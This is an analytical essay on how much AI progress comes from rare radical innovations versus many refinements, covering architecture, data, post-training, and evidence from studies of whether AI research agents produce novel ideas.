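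### Long waits and late recognition

A 3,360-fold gain over the 11 years from 2012 to 2023 averages about 2.1-fold a year. Without the two large changes, the remaining 2.6-fold gain averages only 9% a year. Progress was therefore below the 2.1-fold average in most years and far above it in 2017. Gundlach and colleagues describe a similar pattern, in which years of small improvements lead up to a larger transition.

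Only one of the two changes is radical by the definition used here. The Chinchilla rule kept the transformer and its training method but corrected the ratio of training data to model size, so it was incremental. Even so, in these figures it contributed more progress than all the other refinements combined. The benchmark records showed a similar mix of many small steps and rare large ones.

Because the study includes only one radical innovation in 11 years, it cannot show whether the waits between such innovations are getting longer. The result does suggest that a fall in the share of innovations that are radical might matter less than it seems to. If one innovation among a dozen produced most of the gain, a field could produce ever more refinements for each radical innovation and still depend mainly on the radical ones for its progress.

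The dependence on scale also makes recent ideas harder to judge. A method that saves 10% today may save 90% on a computer a thousand times as large, so it can look incremental until compute grows. Waiting for more citations does not solve this problem. Mixture of experts may be an example. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* reports two later studies that put its gain at 7 and 20 rather than 2, and both found that the gain increases with compute. Using 7 in the table above would raise the total to about 11,800. The transformer and the Chinchilla rule would then contribute 77%, or 97% together with mixture of experts.

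Contrary to the fishing-out explanation, Forethought also concludes that more compute can make new ideas easier to find. Some methods may become useful only above a certain scale, so researchers could not have recognised their value earlier. If nobody had discovered the transformer by 2026, even a clumsy version would now beat an LSTM by perhaps a hundred times. If the supply of ideas depends partly on compute in this way, breakthroughs might become scarcer mainly when compute stops growing.

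Other improvements fade with scale. An OpenAI researcher quoted in Epoch AI's *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* says that many innovations look good in small tests but not in large ones. A small test can therefore understate or overstate how much an improvement will help at large scale.

### How far to trust the extrapolation

Gundlach's team ran its final experiments in three days on eight graphics chips. The LSTM runs stopped below 10^17 operations, so the 352-fold gain relies on extending a fitted line over about five orders of magnitude. In the Epoch AI article, one of the researchers behind the 2024 estimate finds the argument about scale plausible but calls this extrapolation "heroic".

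Over that distance, small errors in the slope change the total greatly. If the difference between the exponents for the LSTM and the transformer were 25% smaller or larger, with the measured loss at 10^16 operations held fixed, the total would be anywhere from 485 to 35,860. An earlier version of the paper gave 6,930 for 2023, about twice the present figure. The share is more robust than the total, since the two large changes made up most of the gain in every variation the team tried. The 12% for everything else is also uncertain. The team treats the later refinements as independent of scale because the exponents for the old and modern transformers, 0.089 and 0.093, are close. Taken literally, though, those exponents imply that the benefit of the refinements doubles between 10^15 and 10^22 operations.

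The comparison may also be unfair to the LSTM. Researchers have spent years learning how to tune large transformers but have done little work on scaling LSTMs. SGD seemed much worse than Adam for training transformers until a 2025 study found settings that nearly closed the gap. Equally careful tuning might also narrow the gap between the LSTM and the transformer.

Epoch AI reports Parker Whitfill's criticism that the equation behind the earlier estimate assumes every laboratory has equally good methods at any given date. Without that assumption, the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many benchmarks into one scale and finds a rate well above the 2024 estimate, but its uncertainty is also wide.

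The retraining experiments cannot include methods that companies keep secret. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) compares models from different developers and finds that methods specific to one firm contributed about as much as shared progress to shrinking models while keeping performance nearly constant. Those private methods could include a large innovation or many small ones.

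### Better data

Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same web text, so they could not measure gains from better data. A September 2026 post on Dwarkesh Patel's site, *pretraining progress is mostly data*, reports an experiment that varied both the text and the recipe for building and training a model. The experiment used one published recipe and one published collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025. The researchers trained models using combinations of recipe and text, with up to 10^19 operations, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

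Switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text gave a 12.0-fold gain, and switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe gave a 3.7-fold gain. On a log scale, data contributed about two-thirds of the two gains combined. Multiplied together, the two gains would be 44-fold, but changing both text and recipe gave only about 15-fold over the six years, or 1.57-fold a year. As in the ablations, combining separate estimates overstates the total.

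The period begins after the transformer was introduced, and the researchers removed the effect of the Chinchilla rule by choosing the best model size for each budget. The 3.7-fold gain is therefore another estimate of how much all other changes to model design contributed. That is 24% a year, which is faster than the 9% implied by Gundlach's table but still slow. The gain from data also seems to have come from refinement. The 2019 collection held about 9 billion word fragments from pages that Reddit users had linked to, whereas the 2025 one drew on far more of the web and was filtered by a program trained to recognise useful text. Better data therefore explains some of the progress without being a radical innovation, which weakens the idea that a few large changes explain nearly all of it.

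The cost of matching GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, supports the same conclusion. Karpathy's nanochat program can train a model that matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73, compared with about $43,000 for the original. The LessWrong post tentatively divides this 600-fold saving into factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning methods, 2.5 from tuning the software to the machines and 8 from better data. These are rough guesses chosen to fit the total, by a writer with no experience of training language models, but they suggest that a very large saving is possible without any change as big as the transformer.

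Patel's site cautions that many changes in model design were valuable because they kept very large training runs from breaking down, a benefit that small experiments cannot detect. It also cautions that careful filtering may help small models more than large ones, which can absorb a lot of poor text without harm. Some evidence suggests that data still matters at larger scale. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) cites Nvidia's tests of models with 8 billion weights. Each was trained on a trillion word fragments, which takes nearly 5,000 times the compute of the largest runs on Patel's site. Average scores ranged from 53.2 to 60.1 depending on the collection of text, a larger difference than the new architectural component under study made.

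In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that most past gains came from data, but he sees signs that algorithms have begun to contribute more. Examples include DeepSeek's more compact form of attention and Muon, an alternative to the AdamW optimizer.

### Post-training

All these estimates largely omit what developers do after pre-training, including the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models. The omitted gains can be large. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes 1,480 steps of reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, a short stage compared with the model's earlier training. Scores rose during this stage by about 20 to 30 percentage points on tests resembling the AIME, an American mathematics competition, and by about 10 on a programming benchmark. The developers did not check whether ordinary training on the same material would have raised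 them as much.

Epoch AI lists an estimate that early reasoning models improved as much on some benchmarks as they would have with ten times more training compute. That is larger than the gain from the Chinchilla rule at 2023 scale. If the estimate is roughly right, the large changes came in 2017, 2022 and 2024, which is hard to reconcile with large changes becoming less frequent. But three dates are too few to establish a trend, and reasoning models also use much more compute each time they answer.

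A single multiplier may not be the right measure for reinforcement learning. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) separates changes that help a model approach its best possible score sooner from changes that raise that score. Suppose one method levels off at 60% on a test and another at 80%. No amount of extra compute would bring the weaker method to 70%, so the stronger method's compute-equivalent gain at that score is infinite. According to the *Primer*, better answer checking and better training problems can raise the limit, while changes to the number of attempts or the order of problems mostly affect speed. An innovation that makes a new level of performance possible could therefore be the most important of all and have no finite compute-equivalent gain.

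## Whether AI systems that do research propose radical ideas

The usual reasons for expecting fewer breakthroughs apply to human researchers. A person needs years to reach the edge of a field, and a laboratory can hire only so many people. AI systems can now design experiments, run them and write up the results, so research effort could grow much faster than the number of researchers. How many more radical ideas this would produce depends on what the systems propose. Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, notes that many AI experts see generative AI as a tool for recombining existing information rather than producing fundamentally new ideas.

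### Novelty in TasteVal

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how well AI models choose experiments and learn from the results. Its eight research tasks include selecting training text and fine-tuning existing models. In each run, the model under test describes experiments in words, and a second model, Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code and reports the results. This separates judgement about experiments from programming skill. A run ends after using one H100, a chip for training AI, for 40 hours, or after 120 hours in total.

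Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, who worked under the same limits. If the best human attempt took 40 chip-hours to reach a score and a model took 20, the model's compute multiplier is 40/20 = 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier of the 20 models, at 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Among leading models, the multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

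Recent models reach good solutions much faster than earlier ones did, but their final scores have not risen as sharply and are only slightly better than those of experts. Opus 5.5 improved on a deliberately weak starting solution by only 14% more than the best human attempts did.

To find out whether the models had new ideas, Jaffe and Sherburn sorted submissions into four classes.

| Class | Definition | Share of human submissions |
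|---|---|---|
| Tuned | Follows an existing recipe or obvious standard approach, perhaps with different settings | 20% |
| Composed | Combines published components in a way that is new as a whole, using each much as published | 72% |
| Modified | Changes the structure of at least one borrowed component | 8% |
| Invented | Has at least one structural component that does not exist in the literature | 0% |

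They had Claude Fable 5.0 label 540 submissions, 30 from each of 18 models, split evenly among each model's weakest, middling and strongest runs. Claude had up to 100 steps per submission to search the web for earlier work. They left out GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which almost never chose a final submission themselves.

None of the 540 submissions was Invented. Most submissions from runs with a multiplier below 0.5 were Tuned, and most from runs above 0.5 were Composed. No model released before OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had more than one Modified submission among its 30. There were also no Invented ideas among about 1,600 labelled experiments from the top tenth of runs, which included failed and rejected ones.

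The human experts had no Invented submissions, so the result is not evidence that AI systems are less inventive than people. It may mostly reflect the tasks.

### Whether short tasks can reveal a radical idea

Jaffe and Sherburn keep their tasks secret but published one they did not use. In it, the model must pick 500 million word fragments of training text from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages. It can change some training settings, but the network design and the training program are fixed, so it could not submit a better design than the transformer. In all eight tasks, the model is also given the problem, but a radical innovation often begins with the choice of problem.

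The amount of compute also matters, because small experiments could reveal some large ideas and miss others. Opus 5.5 proposed about 24 experiments per run, which allows about 1.7 chip-hours for each. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second in the usual training format, so a typical experiment used no more than about 6 × 10^18 operations. By the estimates of Gundlach and colleagues, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM would be obvious at that scale, but the Chinchilla rule would make almost no difference.

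A contest for the best score within 40 hours favours refinement, because a new method often needs a lot of tuning before it beats an old one. The tasks also come with a reliable measure of progress, which people exploring a new approach may lack. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring rule on four tasks, the multipliers of both models they tested fell by about half, but with so few tasks neither fall was statistically significant.

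The labels don't correspond exactly to radical and incremental innovation. Training on human feedback joined language models to reinforcement learning, which both already existed, so a strict judge might label it Composed. A component labelled Invented could also be useless. The labelling model also had to decide whether an idea appeared anywhere in the literature, and it could miss an obscure precedent or give too much weight to a loose resemblance.

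Chance could also explain part of the result. Morris's list has three breakthroughs from a period when Epoch AI recorded 802 notable models, or about one for every 267 models. If ideas that large were equally common among submissions, a sample of 540 would have a 13% chance of containing none. The 1,600 further experiments make chance a less likely explanation, although many of them came from the same runs.

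### Why novel ideas matter for acceleration

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* asks when AI progress could keep accelerating without any growth in human labour or training compute. Better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and more effort produces better algorithms. The acceleration sustains itself if

r × e × c > 1

Here *r* is the percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency that eventually follows from 1% more research effort, *e* is the proportional rise in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and *c* is the number of index points gained when the natural logarithm of efficiency rises by one. The paper estimates *r* at about 1, because effort and efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, and *c* at about 6.5. So *e* must exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%. Each index point requires a gain of about 15%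 in algorithmic efficiency, so gaining one point must raise research effort by at least that much to produce the next.

There is little evidence about *e*. Anthropic engineers reported a fourfold gain in productivity from using Claude, over a period in which the company's models rose by 16 index points. That puts *e* at ln 4 ÷ 16, or about 9% per point, though the economists think the fourfold figure is probably too high. For AI progress to be self-sustaining, the gain would have had to be nearly 12-fold. The economists conclude that progress is probably not self-sustaining yet, but that *e* seems to be rising.

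Even if AI progress passed this threshold, it could stall again. If training a model requires two processes that each use 50 units of compute, and AI cuts the compute for one of them by a factor of 100, the total falls from 100 units to 50.5. Further work on that process can never reduce the total below 50. The economists call a burst of progress that stalls in this way a "growth spurt". They expect AI to help most where results take few resources to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with new architectures. Agents may therefore keep producing refinements while major breakthroughs still depend on people. They also allow for spillovers, in which an agent working on a narrow problem discovers a method with much wider uses.

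Tom Cunningham, the paper's lead author, had earlier addressed the same problem with Manish Shetty. Their *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026) starts from the common observation that AI agents have so far taken only the low-hanging fruit, and compares an agent to a robot that helps someone pick apples. Jaffe and Sherburn cite it for the view that self-sustaining acceleration depends on AI systems having novel ideas. This is the fishing-out argument at a faster pace, since agents could quickly use up the easy refinements, and progress would then slow until a new idea supplied more.

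Jaffe and Sherburn are more optimistic about the threshold. They calculate that if experimental judgement improves as fast in real laboratories as on their tasks, the condition could hold in a laboratory where AI directs every experiment and no research money goes to people. If a third of the money still goes to people, the condition holds only when more capable AI researchers bring an unusually large benefit and experiments take no more than about 30% of spending. The calculation also assumes that the recent trend continues, but they warn that it may slow if further gains require novel ideas.

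### Open-ended questions

Most research has no score that shows progress along the way. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model for tables of data receives data unlike what it was built for. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and rented chips for each question. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results.

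The agents did all the engineering, including repairing faulty computing environments and running hundreds of experiments, and produced two complete papers. But the graders rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The graders thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and close to their own early ideas, and gave the finished papers 3 and 2 out of 4 for originality. The agents mainly went wrong when those hypotheses failed. The agent working on tables considered six approaches, rejected them all within 14 hours, and spent most of the remaining time defending a negative result. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. AI reviewers repeatedly criticised the drafts, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. David Africa, one of the graders, said the hypotheses "grew narrower and less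 interesting as it discarded each one".

The agents started with their most ambitious hypotheses and dropped them after small, weak tests, so they ended up with their least interesting ones. This behaviour would filter out radical ideas even if the agents proposed them. Agents that worked this way would have abandoned neural networks, which performed worse than other methods for years.

Two questions are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. The original researchers had worked for months and used far more computing time. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some core members of their team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. However, a rerun of the question about tables with GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own agent software, produced many of the same failures.

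Newer models may do better, since the compute multiplier of Opus 5.5 on TasteVal is 2.7 times that of Opus 4.8. But a paper good enough for NeurIPS need not be radical, and acceptance is a noisy signal. When the conference had two committees review the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would be rejected if the process were repeated.

### Company figures and mathematics

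AI companies report much greater automation, though the figures are their own. Anthropic now finds that human review of code is the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites Anthropic's report that code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, and OpenAI's report that the share of research compute spent on running its own coding models grew 100-fold in six months. These figures measure the volume of work and not where the ideas came from, since a model can write all the code for an experiment that a person thought of.

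Anthropic also compared Claude's research decisions with those of the company's human researchers. Claude Mythos Preview made the better decision 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. This suggests AI judgement is improving, but the better decision need not involve a new approach.

Mathematics offers a different test, because a computer can check some results. Kirgis and colleagues list AlphaEvolve, a 2025 system in which a language model proposes programs and an automatic test selects among them. Its developers reported improvements on mathematical problems. A formal check can establish that a proof or construction is correct, but experts still have to compare it with earlier work to see whether the idea is new, and it takes time to see whether other mathematicians build on it. Even a radical mathematical result would be indirect evidence about radical innovation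 in AI, because a new theorem is not a new AI method.

### The effect on the number and the share

Easier refinement could increase the number of breakthroughs. More efficient algorithms let researchers test more ideas on the same chips, and Scott Alexander expects AI researchers to bring the next paradigm sooner. But if agents can use every available chip for small, reliable improvements, a laboratory may leave less capacity for riskier ideas.

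The share of innovations that are radical is more likely to fall, since the evidence so far is that AI mostly adds refinements. Suppose a field produces 1,000 innovations a year, four of them radical. If AI multiplies the refinements by five and the radical innovations by 1.5, the field produces 4,986 innovations a year, six of them radical. The radical share falls from 0.4% to about 0.12%, even though the number of radical innovations rises.

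The effect on breakthroughs per researcher depends on whether AI systems count as researchers. If only people count, the field in this example makes 50% more breakthroughs per researcher, because the number of people is the same. If AI systems also count and do four times as much research as the people, total effort is five times what it was, and breakthroughs per unit of effort have fallen by 70%.
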